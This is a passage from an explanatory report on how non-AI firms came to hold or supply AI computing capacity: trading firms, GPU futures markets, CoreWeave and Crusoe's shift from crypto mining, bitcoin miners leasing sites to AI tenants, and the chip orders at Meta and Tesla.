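Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because releasing a language model trained on public text would not reveal a firm's trading strategies. High-Flyer keeps its strategies private while DeepSeek publishes detailed papers. Trading firms do guard their own models closely, and Charles Martinez of G-Research, another London trading firm, says his researchers cannot tell friends at OpenAI what they have achieved. Outsiders therefore know little about this work, and one of these firms could have trained a capable general-purpose model for its own use without telling anyone.

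High-Flyer had no chatbot or search engine when it founded DeepSeek, and Ubiquant's founders produced models trained largely on web text, so the lack of text data or a product doesn't explain much about why the three firms stayed in trading either. A newcomer in the United States or Britain would, however, face well-funded developers that already have hundreds of millions of users. High-Flyer's cluster was rare in China but would have been much less unusual in the United States, where its owner would also have had less to gain from a model like those already on sale.

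Trading firms also have trouble keeping the people they would need to build language models. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* reports that HRT has lost several employees to OpenAI and that researchers from the investment firm Two Sigma have gone to Anthropic. Trading firms typically pay new machine-learning PhDs $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year, but AI developers can offer shares that may multiply in value and work that researchers can discuss publicly. A trading firm that trained its staff to build language models might lose them to companies such as OpenAI.

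But fear of losing staff could also lead a firm towards general AI, since interesting research is one way to keep people. HRT has an AI lab, and XTX has set up a machine-learning research group called XTY Labs. Minsky's answer to researchers who want to work on general intelligence is that trading is "AGI complete", meaning that anyone who tries to predict prices well enough will run into every unsolved problem in AI. He says this when recruiting, but researchers who believe him have less reason to leave or to ask for a language-model project.

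None of this fully explains the difference between Gerko and Liang. Gerko has money, hardware and a clear interest in research beyond trading. XTX has funded prizes and grants for AI that does mathematics, including a $9 million fund and a $2 million prize. But he has chosen to support other people's work and keep his own cluster for trading. Liang wanted to build general AI himself and was willing to use his firm's money for it. That choice would have been more expensive for Jane Street and XTX because they had another use for their GPUs, but a determined owner could have afforded it.

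### Buying shares in AI companies

A trading firm can also profit from AI without building any models. Jane Street bought $1 billion of CoreWeave shares at $109 each alongside its cloud deal. ServerNews' *Трейдинговая компания Jane Street закупит облачные ИИ-мощности CoreWeave на $6 млрд* reports that the firm had already taken part in a $650 million CoreWeave funding round in 2024, and lists the AI chip designer MatX and the nuclear reactor company X-energy among its investments. The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) lists the firm among CoreWeave's five largest shareholders.

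Jane Street also invested $35 million in Antithesis, a company that uses AI to find software faults, according to Ekonomim's *Wall Street’in gizemli devi Jane Street yapay zekâ yarışında öne çıktı*, which cites a Wall Street Journal article. These investments may matter a good deal to its results. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) says that the rising value of its stakes in private companies was increasing its profits. CoreWeave has been publicly traded since March 2025, so those gains must have come from other holdings.

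Jane Street's shares in AI developers let it gain if those developers succeed, which makes it less urgent for the firm to become one. Shares are also easier to sell than an unfinished laboratory, and they leave the firm's researchers free to work on trading. The investments are consistent with Jane Street staying in trading, but they probably didn't cause it, because a firm that made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 could have bought the shares and also paid for a small laboratory.

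Because CoreWeave is also its supplier, Jane Street could lose both its investment and some of its computing capacity if the company failed. McMurray reports in *The impending boom of compute trading markets* that CoreWeave's share price fell by about 15 per cent within one week in October 2026 before recovering. Prices for insurance against CoreWeave's default implied a 60 per cent chance that it would fail within five years.

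### Trading GPU capacity

Some trading firms now want to trade computing power itself, as they trade oil or electricity. Don Wilson, founder of the Chicago firm DRW, co-founded the marketplace Compute Exchange at the start of 2025. DRW has advertised for researchers to price computing power. It also rented a dedicated cluster of B300s for its own use in August 2026. Jump hired the founders of the GPU-trading startup Itô Markets in October 2026 to lead a new compute desk.

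A GPU-hour is more like electricity than oil because nobody can store it. If oil for delivery next year is much more expensive than oil today, a trader can buy oil now, store it and sell it later, which pulls the two prices together. An unused GPU-hour is lost, so next year's price depends mostly on expected supply and demand, and traders have few past prices to learn from.

Wilson imagines a futures contract for every month. A data-centre owner who expects to rent out GPUs at $7 an hour could sell futures at that price. If the rent fell to $5, the owner would earn $2 an hour less from customers but gain $2 an hour on the futures. Selling 36 monthly contracts would fix the owner's income for three years and make it easier to borrow to buy chips. An AI developer could buy the same contracts to protect itself from rising rents.

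Such contracts can settle in cash, which leaves the GPUs with whoever had them. Only a contract that delivers machine time, or an ordinary sublet, moves capacity from a trading firm to an AI developer. Informal resale of this kind already happens. In November 2026, after new American restrictions on Chinese customers, data centres in Asia were trying to find American buyers for capacity they could no longer rent out as planned. The price of a B300 had fallen by 7 per cent since the end of October.

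The market is still small and easy to distort. Much of the trading is done by individuals in San Francisco who know the AI industry but often lack experience in pricing. Wong and Graham (2026), in *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, recall earlier trouble in other markets. Banks manipulated the interest-rate benchmark Libor for years, and the United States banned onion futures in 1958 after traders cornered the market.

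Buying GPU-hours from many sellers also does not provide the single fast network that a frontier training run needs. Smaller lots are useful for experiments and for answering users' requests, but to train a large model on a trading firm's hardware, an AI developer would probably still have to negotiate for a whole cluster.

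## CoreWeave, Crusoe and the bitcoin miners: from cryptocurrency to renting out AI capacity

Jane Street and XTX kept their GPUs in trading because trading paid well, but cryptocurrency mining became less profitable. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped paying for GPU mining, and in April 2024 bitcoin's rules halved the number of new coins that miners earn. Several mining companies have since moved into AI. Some became neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPU clusters, while others became landlords to neoclouds and cloud companies.

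CoreWeave started with GPUs and knew how to run them, while Crusoe knew how to find power and build next to it. The bitcoin miners had large grid connections, which became scarce just as their mining machines were becoming less profitable.

### CoreWeave's mining years

Michael Intrator and Brian Venturo worked for a New York company that bet on natural gas prices. In 2016 they bought a GPU, set it up on a pool table in their office and began mining Ethereum. In 2017 they founded Atlantic Crypto with Brannin McBee, another commodities trader. According to The Stack, the business grew in a New Jersey garage and was once the largest Ethereum mining operation in the United States.

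Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, and the company now called CoreWeave began renting its GPUs to other businesses. It took that name in December 2019. The AI boom later brought it more demand than its founders could have imagined, according to Fortune (2024).

Much of the early cloud work suited mining hardware. A film studio, for example, can render each frame on a different card, so the cards hardly need to communicate. Sacra's *CoreWeave's pivot to GPU cloud* describes the change as selling the same core asset to new customers. This fits rendering, but training large models needed different machines. The Block notes that CoreWeave was already in AI before it lost its mining business. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained its language model GPT-NeoX-20B on CoreWeave's cloud before Ethereum mining ended. The group's 2022 paper lists 96 A100s in 12 servers, with NVLink between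 the GPUs. Nobody would have bought such servers to mine Ethereum, because miners had no use for the expensive links.

CoreWeave was still a small company in 2022. Its *Prospectus*, published for its stock-market debut in March 2025, gives revenue of $15.8 million for that year, only 20 per cent of it from customers who had committed to a contract. Mining brought in another $9.7 million, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). The article calls this 61 per cent of total revenue, which is probably a mistake, because the prospectus treats mining as a discontinued business and leaves it out of the $15.8 million. Mining's share of the combined total was about 38 per cent.

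### How much of the mining hardware is left

CoreWeave's accounts don't list its old mining cards, but they do put a ceiling on their importance. At the end of 2023 the company's property and equipment had cost $3,601 million before depreciation. During that year it had paid $2,943 million for equipment and received another $482 million worth that it had not yet paid for:

$3,601 million − $2,943 million − $482 million ≈ $176 million

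This is roughly what CoreWeave had bought before 2023 and still held. By the end of 2024 the total had reached $12,880 million, so the older purchases made up about 1.4 per cent of it. The calculation ignores disposals and some smaller accounting items. The older purchases also include A100s and other equipment that CoreWeave bought for its cloud business, so the share that came from mining was almost certainly below 1 per cent.

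The share has since shrunk further. CoreWeave's capital spending was $6.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $76 million a day, compared with the $72 million it paid for equipment in all of 2022.

Nearly all of CoreWeave's present fleet is therefore AI hardware that it bought new as an AI cloud company. It grew from three data centres in 2022 to 32 at the end of 2024, when it had more than 250,000 GPUs, according to Wikipedia. Mining gave the founders some early GPUs, experience of running them day and night, and a reason to look for other customers before their competitors did.

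### What the end of Ethereum mining released

Checking each guess at Ethereum's mining puzzle required fetching data from random places in a file of several gigabytes, so a card's mining speed depended mostly on its memory. GPUs did well because they have fast memory.

On 15 September 2022 the network switched to proof of stake, in which people deposit coins for the right to confirm transactions and can lose part of the deposit if they cheat. A GPU gives them no advantage. In mid-2022 the network had been making about 900 trillion guesses a second, and a good gaming card managed about 60 million. If such cards had done all the work, the number involved would have been:

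900 × 10^12 ÷ (60 × 10^6) = 15 million cards

The true number was probably lower, because specialised machines did some of the mining. But the main source of income from millions of GPUs disappeared on the same day. Other cryptocurrencies that people could mine with GPUs were far too small to replace it, so many owners sold their cards. In the quarter ending in October 2022, Nvidia's gaming revenue was 51 per cent lower than a year earlier. Demand for computers was also falling after the pandemic, so the mining cards explain only part of the drop.

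This did little to increase the supply of chips for frontier AI. A typical gaming card of the time had 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 10-gigabyte card can train a model of at most about 600 million parameters, before counting the memory needed to process text.

The connections between the cards and the computer were even worse. Miners often attached each card through a single PCIe lane, which carries about 1 gigabyte per second at best. High-Flyer's PCIe slots carried about 27 gigabytes per second, and its engineers still had to write their own communication software. To train a model with 500 million parameters, each card in a ring would have to send almost 2 gigabytes of gradients per step. That would take about two seconds on a mining rig, and the cards would spend most of their time waiting. An owner could move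 the cards to better servers, but the cards would still have too little memory for a large model.

Nvidia sold a mining card, the CMP 170HX, that used the same basic chip as the A100, but it had only 8 gigabytes of memory and a very slow connection to the rest of the computer. Some miners had more suitable hardware. The Canadian miner HIVE, for example, had bought professional cards with more memory and later rented some of them out for AI work. But in 2023, AI developers were waiting months for H100s while millions of former mining cards were for sale. They probably would not have waited if the old cards had been a usable substitute.

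### How CoreWeave paid for a new fleet

CoreWeave grew mainly on borrowed money, which it could raise because its customers signed long contracts. Mining profits couldn't have paid for its AI clusters, since its shareholders' equity was only about $18 million at the start of 2022. High-Flyer, by contrast, bought 10,000 A100s with its earnings as a trading firm.

Usually, an AI developer or a large technology company first agrees to rent a whole cluster for several years. Lockwood, who writes about high-performance computing, gives an average term of four years, with 15 to 25 per cent of the price paid in advance. The contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer owes a minimum amount even if it leaves the GPUs idle. CoreWeave can then borrow against the contract and the chips, buy the hardware, and repay the lenders from the monthly rent. By the end of 2024, lenders had committed $12.9 billion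 to CoreWeave. Customers with such commitments provided 96 per cent of its revenue that year, up from 20 per cent in 2022.

This shifts a good deal of risk to the lenders and to the customers who pay in advance. It also makes CoreWeave depend heavily on a few customers. Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024. If one of these customers failed, CoreWeave would still owe money on chips that were losing value quickly.

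CoreWeave's skill at running clusters is harder to measure than its spending. The company points to a test in June 2023, nine months after it stopped mining, in which its cluster of about 3,500 H100 GPUs completed a standard training benchmark in 11 minutes, 29 times faster than the next competitor. Both size and good engineering help a cluster finish the benchmark faster, so the ratio is weak evidence of how well CoreWeave ran each chip. But the company could evidently make thousands of GPUs work on one job, probably with a lot of help from Nvidia.

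### Crusoe: from gas flares to Abilene

Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018 to use natural gas that oil companies were burning off. Oil wells often bring up gas too, and without a pipeline nearby, the operator may have no way to sell it. Crusoe placed generators at such wells and used the electricity to run bitcoin-mining computers in containers. Bitcoin mining suited these remote sites because it needs little more than power and a modest internet connection, and Crusoe could move the containers when a well ran low.

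The bitcoin machines were no use for AI, so Crusoe bought GPUs for the cloud service it began offering in 2022. In March 2025 it announced the sale of its mining business to NYDIG, a bitcoin company. NYDIG took over the flare-gas operation, with more than 400 container data centres, their generators and about 135 employees. Crusoe kept its GPU cloud, its business of designing and building data centres, and its factories for electrical equipment.

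Crusoe had therefore parted with nearly all its mining hardware before most of its AI capacity existed. It kept its experience of putting computers where power was available, rather than bringing power to existing data centres.

Crusoe's best-known project is the site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses as part of its Stargate programme. Crusoe designed it for eight buildings and about 1.2 gigawatts of power, a hundred times what Meta's GPUs drew while training the largest Llama 3 model. Lancium, an energy company that had once planned to host bitcoin miners there, provided the land and the grid connection. Crusoe develops the buildings with outside investors, Oracle leases them and fills them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle.

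Abilene is thus a good example of repurposed plans for power, though a weak one of repurposed mining hardware. The site also has gas turbines with a capacity of about 360 megawatts, and Crusoe knew this kind of equipment from its years at oil wells. Crusoe also still rents out GPUs itself, and its customers include Jane Street.

### One contract in detail

Bitcoin miners that kept their sites already had large grid connections, which CoreWeave urgently needed. At the end of 2024 CoreWeave had 360 megawatts of power in use and contracts for about 1,300, and many AI companies were looking for more power at the same time. A new connection for hundreds of megawatts can take years, because the grid operator has to study its effects and the local utility may have to build lines and substations.

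Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. That June it agreed to provide about 200 megawatts for CoreWeave's GPUs for 12 years. CoreWeave added more capacity in stages, and an extension in February 2025 brought the total to about 590 megawatts, to be ready between 2025 and 2027. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) gives the contract's value at that point as $10.2 billion. The rent works out as:

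$10.2 billion ÷ (12 years × 590 MW) ≈ $1.44 million per megawatt per year

CoreWeave's prospectus mentions "more than 500 MW" from Core Scientific, the figure for the end of 2024. Dividing the later price by this earlier capacity would overstate the rent by about a sixth.

The rent is attractive compared with what a miner could earn from bitcoin. After the 2024 halving, a mine with reasonably modern machines might make 40,000 trillion guesses a second for each megawatt. If every 1,000 trillion guesses a second earned $50 a day, the mine would take in $730,000 a year per megawatt. Electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour would cost about $394,000, leaving $336,000 to pay for staff and for new machines every few years. CoreWeave pays more than four times that per megawatt, on a fixed contract, and also covers the electricity. It agreed to finance much of the conversion as well, with part of that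 money credited against its rent.

CoreWeave can afford this rent because its own customers pay far more. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was $747 million on 360 megawatts, or about $8.3 million per megawatt per year. That is almost six times the rent it pays Core Scientific. CoreWeave spends most of the difference on chips, interest and electricity.

The 590 megawatts cover only the computers, not cooling. That is enough to run about 185,000 to 225,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, at the 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack cited earlier. xAI's Colossus had a similar number of GPUs in early 2025, although they were older and each used less power. But Core Scientific's sites are spread across several states, so a single training run could not easily use them all.

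In July 2025 CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, which would have made it the owner of the sites it was renting. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October, apparently because they thought their company was worth more.

### What other bitcoin miners have signed

Other miners have followed Core Scientific's example. The companies announced these contracts between 2024 and the end of 2025, and the last column divides each contract's value by its megawatts and years:

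| Miner | Tenant | Megawatts | Value | Years | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 | $10.2 billion | 12 | $1.4 million |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack | 360 | $6.7 billion | 10 | $1.9 million |
| Cipher | Amazon | 300 | $5.5 billion | 15 | $1.2 million |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack | 245 | $7.0 billion | 15 | $1.9 million |
| IREN | Microsoft | 200 | $9.7 billion | 5 | $9.7 million |

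The megawatt figures may not be exactly comparable, since some companies count only the power for computers and others may include cooling. Even so, IREN's price is far above the rest because IREN supplies the GPUs as well as the site. It agreed to buy $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment from Dell for the contract, or about $29 million per megawatt. IREN has therefore become a neocloud and faces the same risk from ageing chips as CoreWeave, while the other four companies are mainly landlords.

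Fluidstack is a young neocloud, so banks might have been reluctant to lend against a ten-year lease it had signed. Google guaranteed part of the rent Fluidstack owes to TeraWulf and Hut 8, so banks can lend to these miners almost as if Google were the tenant. The capacity Fluidstack leases from Hut 8 is for Anthropic, so Hut 8's direct customer is not the company that uses the chips. Such chains also make know-your-customer rules harder to apply.

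### Rebuilding a mine for GPUs

The tenant can use the land, the substation and the right to draw power largely as they are. Most of what stands between the substation and the chips has to change:

- Bitcoin machines draw about 3 kilowatts each, and fans can cool them with outside air in a simple shed. A single Vera Rubin rack draws as much as 60 or more such machines and needs liquid cooling, with pipes to every rack and equipment outside to get rid of the heat.
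- A mine that loses power for an hour loses an hour's income. An AI cluster can lose work on every GPU in a training run, so its owner needs batteries, a second route for the electricity and usually backup generators.
- Each bitcoin machine works alone and exchanges very little data. CoreWeave estimates that one cluster of 32,000 GPUs can need about 600 miles of fibre cable and 80,000 fibre connections, as well as fast storage and good links to the outside world.
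- The building itself has to keep out dust and moisture and carry much heavier racks. Developers often find it easier to put up a new building beside the old sheds.

A simple bitcoin mine might cost under $1 million per megawatt to build, while an AI data centre commonly costs around $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Very little of the money already spent on a mine therefore carries over. Developers who convert a mine mainly save the years they would otherwise wait for power.

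Even a mining site's grid connection may need changes before it suits an AI tenant. Some miners get cheap electricity because they promise to switch off when the grid is short of power. AI tenants rarely want to do that, so the site's owner may have to negotiate new terms or install backup generators.

Galaxy Digital took a little over 15 months to deliver the first 133 megawatts to CoreWeave at Helios, a former bitcoin mine in West Texas that already had power. It signed the lease in March 2025 and had delivered the capacity by 6 July 2026, according to a headline listed in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Files Automatic Shelf Registration for Multi-Security Offerings*. Conversions can also run late. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a data-centre developer was behind schedule, and press reports identified the site as Core Scientific's in Denton, Texas.

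### Which frontier developers rent this capacity

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all rent from CoreWeave. OpenAI signed its first direct contract in March 2025, and two extensions that year raised the total to about $22.4 billion. According to Fortune (2025), deals with Meta, OpenAI and the AI startup Poolside nearly doubled CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue to $55.6 billion in a single quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave gained Anthropic as a customer and signed a further $21 billion deal with Meta. CoreWeave (2026) told investors that it served nine of the top ten AI companies outside China and that ten customers had each committed at least $1 billion. CoreWeave chose the top ten itself, but its contracts leave little doubt that most leading developers use it.

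By the middle of 2026 CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts in use and about 3.7 under contract, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). The contracted figure had risen to 4.2 gigawatts by its August results call. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026) describes CoreWeave's near-term capacity as effectively sold out, with several customers wanting each new GPU.

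Neither CoreWeave nor the developers publish how this capacity is divided, but older contract figures give some idea. CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of 2024, and in March 2025 it expected up to $11.55 billion more from a new contract with OpenAI, or about 43 per cent of the combined total. Microsoft's share was just under half, and Microsoft may have used some of its capacity to serve OpenAI.

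OpenAI depends much less on CoreWeave than CoreWeave does on OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The CoreWeave contracts made up 1.6 per cent of that. CoreWeave's share of the computing power OpenAI could use at the time was probably higher, because most of the $1.4 trillion was for data centres not yet built.

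Abilene is a larger part of OpenAI's supply. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, and the finished 1.2-gigawatt site would equal more than 60 per cent of that. Hut 8's 245 megawatts are a useful addition for Anthropic, but there is no public figure for how much of Anthropic's computing comes from CoreWeave or from former bitcoin mines.

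## Meta and Tesla: chips ordered for video ranking and driver assistance

Meta and Tesla were buying the same chips that AI developers wanted, unlike Bitcoin miners, whose machines could not train a model. Both are borderline cases of non-AI firms, because Meta had run an AI research laboratory for about a decade and Tesla was training neural networks to drive. But Meta ordered the GPUs to choose short videos for its users, and Tesla ordered them to improve its driver-assistance software, rather than to develop frontier AI.

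### Zuckerberg's account of the Reels order

In April 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained how the company came to have so many GPUs in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta had lacked the hardware to catch up with TikTok as fast as he wanted with Reels, the short-video format it had added to Instagram and Facebook. He therefore decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the other feeds, and then to "double that" in case something else came up. He expected to use the extra half to train large models of some kind, probably also related to content.

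He had given investors a similar account that February. He said on the earnings call that Meta had "under-built" its clusters for Reels, so he chose to build enough capacity for Reels and a second AI service of the same size (Meta, 2024). He recalled that the decision was somewhat controversial.

Patel assumed in his question that the purchases began in 2022 and that the chips were H100s. Zuckerberg gave no date, chip type or quantity. Nvidia only began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so any earlier deliveries would have been A100s or older chips.

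The shortage is well documented. Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023) draws on an internal memo from September 2022 and interviews with 12 people. Until 2022, Meta ran most of its AI work on CPUs, and it had also designed its own chip to run finished models. Two of the people interviewed said this combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs. Executives cancelled the chip's wide release and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. Only one source described the order, and Meta declined to comment on it.

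High-Flyer paid about $13,800 per GPU for its complete A100 cluster, and a shipment of H100s meant for Tesla was worth about $42,000 per chip. At those prices, a $2 billion order would contain roughly 48,000 to 145,000 GPUs. An order of that size could have supported a second service as well as Reels, but nobody outside Meta knows how many GPUs Reels needed. The Next Platform, a trade publication, could not establish how many GPUs Meta had in 2022.

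Executives' statements at the time give little support to the story that Meta was building a reserve of computing capacity for an unknown service. In October 2022, Meta (2022) told investors that it expected capital spending of $32–33 billion that year and $34–39 billion in 2023, with AI capacity responsible for nearly all the growth. In their prepared remarks, executives justified the spending by its benefits to Feed, Reels and ads, and did not mention a reserve. But they had a reason not to mention one, because analysts were already questioning the spending and Meta had only $173 million of free cash flow left after spending $9.5 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter just ended.

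In February 2023 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels". Any surplus Meta had was therefore probably in chips still on order rather than in idle machines. Her remark does not rule out small research projects such as LLaMA 65B, which Meta released that month and which had used 2,048 GPUs for about three weeks.

It is therefore well established that Meta ordered GPUs on a new scale for recommendations before ChatGPT came out. The only evidence that Zuckerberg deliberately doubled the order is his own account. He admitted that he made the decision because Meta had fallen behind, which makes the account more believable. But by 2024 he was also defending a plan to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and an earlier expensive purchase that had paid off helped his case.

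### Why recommending videos takes GPUs

Facebook's feed originally ranked posts from a user's friends and the pages they followed, so there were thousands of candidates. Reels can show a video from anyone, which increased the pool to hundreds of millions. In a history of its infrastructure, Meta (2025) says this is when it began to need GPUs.

A recommendation system stores an embedding for each video, a list of numbers chosen so that similar videos have similar lists. It can describe a user in the same way, based on what they have watched. To estimate how well the two match, it multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, and a user who mostly watches cooking has (0.9, 0.1):

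cooking video (0.8, 0.2): 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

football video (0.1, 0.9): 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Real embeddings are much longer, and doing this for many users and videos at once is a matrix multiplication. A quick comparison like this can narrow the pool to a few thousand videos. A larger model then ranks those, taking into account the order in which the user watched earlier videos.

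The embedding tables can be enormous. A hypothetical table with a billion entries of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, takes up 256 gigabytes, more than three of the larger A100s can hold, so engineers spread such tables over many GPUs. Each training example needs only a few rows, but these may be on different machines, so the GPUs spend a lot of time fetching and exchanging data. In slides on its AI hardware, Meta lists moving data as the main bottleneck for ranking models and computation as the main one for language models.

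The models also need constant retraining, because people keep uploading videos and users' interests change. Engineers train many variants to see which keeps people watching, so a shortage of GPUs slows improvements to the product. Li told investors in 2022 that a single advance in scaling up the recommendation models had increased watch time for Reels on Facebook by 15 per cent. Meta could justify a large GPU order with gains like that, even without plans for a chatbot.

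### From hundreds of jobs to one

Meta's slides describe a ranking cluster that it used from 2021, with 252 racks of two GPU servers each. At eight GPUs per server, that makes 4,032 GPUs. The cluster ran hundreds of training jobs at a time, each using tens to hundreds of GPUs.

Language models reversed this pattern, and Meta moved towards fewer jobs, but "incredibly large ones" (Meta, 2024). Within a few weeks, engineers had to increase the typical job from 128 GPUs to 2,000 and then 4,000. Meta's clusters had about 4,000 GPUs at the time, so the engineers were probably using whole ranking clusters, or very similar machines, for language models. This is the closest Meta's published history comes to a direct reuse of recommendation hardware.

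The chips could do the new work, but the engineers had to make them much more reliable, because a fault could now stop a job running on 4,000 GPUs instead of 128. Meta reports that it and its partners eventually reduced the rate of interruptions about fiftyfold.

Meta also had to redesign its data centres, work it had begun in order to support recommendations. According to the 2022 memo and people who spoke to Reuters, the new GPU clusters needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much network capacity as the older data centres had. Meta paused or cancelled data centres in four places during the redesign. On a call in February 2023, Meta (2023) told analysts that the new design could hold machines for AI or for other work, and that it could start each site with less capacity and quickly add more when needed. This flexibility hedged against uncertain demand, and is better documented than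 the doubled GPU order.

### The chips behind Llama

Meta had a separate cluster for research, the AI Research SuperCluster, which it announced in 2022 with 16,000 A100s. Meta (2024) says the cluster helped build its first generation of advanced AI models. Meta had bought these GPUs for AI research, so that work needed no repurposed hardware.

For Llama 3 it used newer machines. In late 2023 Meta built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s, one with an InfiniBand network and the other with an Ethernet-based alternative called RoCE, so that it could compare them. Meta (2024) confirms that it used this design to train Llama 3. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took:

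6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The table shows estimates of how long this would have taken on each kind of cluster. The estimates assume that the A100s would have run as fast as they did for LLaMA 65B, that the ranking cluster also had A100s, and that the H100s would have reached 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Cluster | Main purpose | GPUs used | Estimated training time |
|---|---|---|---|
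| Ranking cluster (2021) | recommendations | 4,032 | 2 years |
| Research SuperCluster (2022) | AI research | 16,000 | 6 months |
| H100 cluster (late 2023) | AI, including Llama 3 | 16,384 | 10 weeks |

A spare ranking cluster would therefore have been no use for Llama 3's largest model. If the Reels order contributed directly, it was through H100s that arrived later, and no public record connects that order to particular machines. By late 2023, Meta's generative AI team had also existed for most of a year. Meta describes the two clusters as a way to train ever larger language models, so it was probably building them for that purpose even if it had first ordered some of the chips for Reels.

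The 16,384 GPUs were less than 5 per cent of the H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta used much of the fleet to train models for Reels and the feeds, and needed an unusually large share of its computing power to serve its users. So Meta could train one language model on a cluster larger than High-Flyer's without taking much computing power from its main business.

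Meta later emptied five data centres that had been running its apps to assemble a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. The work took only months. A company without those buildings might have waited years for a power connection.

Recommendation models have since grown to a similar scale. In August 2026 Meta (2026) described GEM, its large model for recommending ads, as combining features of a recommendation system and a language model. Meta had quadrupled the compute used to train GEM in 12 months and doubled its utilisation to 20–25 per cent, still well below the 38–43 per cent it achieved with Llama 3. Its engineers could not use the software and methods developed for language models unchanged, and had to redesign much of the system around GEM. So even within one company, moving GPUs between the two kinds of work can require substantial engineering.

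### The H100s that went to X instead of Tesla

Tesla trains its driver-assistance software, which it calls Full Self-Driving, on video from its cars. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also controlled the social network X and the AI developer xAI, which he founded in 2023. In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails about how he was dividing chips among his companies.

According to a December 2023 memo quoted by Electrek (2024), Musk was prioritizing X by redirecting to it 12,000 H100s "originally slated for Tesla". In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June, so Tesla would receive the same number of chips, but later. Altchek (2024), in *Emails Show Elon Musk Diverted a $500 Million Shipment of Nvidia Chips*, adds that the exchange could delay Tesla's work on autonomous cars and humanoid robots.

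Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on and that they "would have just sat in a warehouse". According to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla*, he said an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was nearly complete and would house 50,000 H100s.

This defence is plausible, because 12,000 H100s need roughly 17 megawatts once servers and cooling are included, and few companies have that much power and cooling to spare. But Musk also ran Tesla, so he shared responsibility for its lack of space. It is also unclear whether Tesla could have found space elsewhere, for example by renting it.

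The cost to Tesla depends on whether Musk was right about the space. Suppose Tesla could have used the chips at once, and that half of the replacements arrived in January and half in June, an average delay of three and a half months. It would then have lost:

12,000 GPUs × 3.5 months × 730 hours ≈ 31 million GPU-hours

Those roughly 30 million GPU-hours would be worth about $61 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, and are 11 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. But Tesla lost almost nothing if the chips would otherwise have stayed in a warehouse.

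The emails also raised doubts about what Musk had told Tesla's investors. In April 2024 he said that Tesla would increase its active H100s from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year, and a few days later he wrote that Tesla would spend $10 billion on AI computing in 2024. An Nvidia employee wrote that his remarks conflicted with Tesla's bookings, though AllSides' *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips* (2024) does not give the size of the gap. Musk's own figures are consistent, since the 50,000 GPUs planned for Texas account for the whole increase.

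Within days of the CNBC report, Tesla shareholders, including a Cleveland pension fund, sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Tesla. They alleged that Musk had founded a competitor to Tesla and diverted staff and chips to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren also cited the redirected GPUs in a letter to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest.

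It is less clear whether the 12,000 chips helped train xAI's Grok models. The memo named X as the recipient, and X needed computing power for its own recommendations. But X and xAI worked closely together, and when xAI bought X in early 2025, it acquired any of the chips that X still owned.

### Tesla's own clusters and Dojo

Tesla did fill the Texas extension. It reported finishing a cluster there called Cortex at the end of 2024. Cortex had about 50,000 H100s, making it about twice the size of either cluster Meta had built for Llama 3, and Tesla added 16,000 of Nvidia's newer H200s in 2025. Tesla used Cortex for driving software and robots and did not release a general-purpose language model.

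Tesla had also tried to become less dependent on Nvidia. In 2021 it presented the D1, a chip it had designed for Dojo, its computer for training AI on video. Musk disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, saying it made little sense to split Tesla's engineers between two very different chip designs. The company focused on chips for its cars and robots, hoping the chips could also do some training. In January 2026 Musk said work on a third version of Dojo would restart.

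Dojo would have been much harder to hand over than the H100s. Tesla had designed it for video and written special software for it, whereas an H100 works equally well for driving software and for a chatbot. Musk could swap Tesla's delivery with X's because both firms had ordered the same standard product.

### One controller, different shareholders

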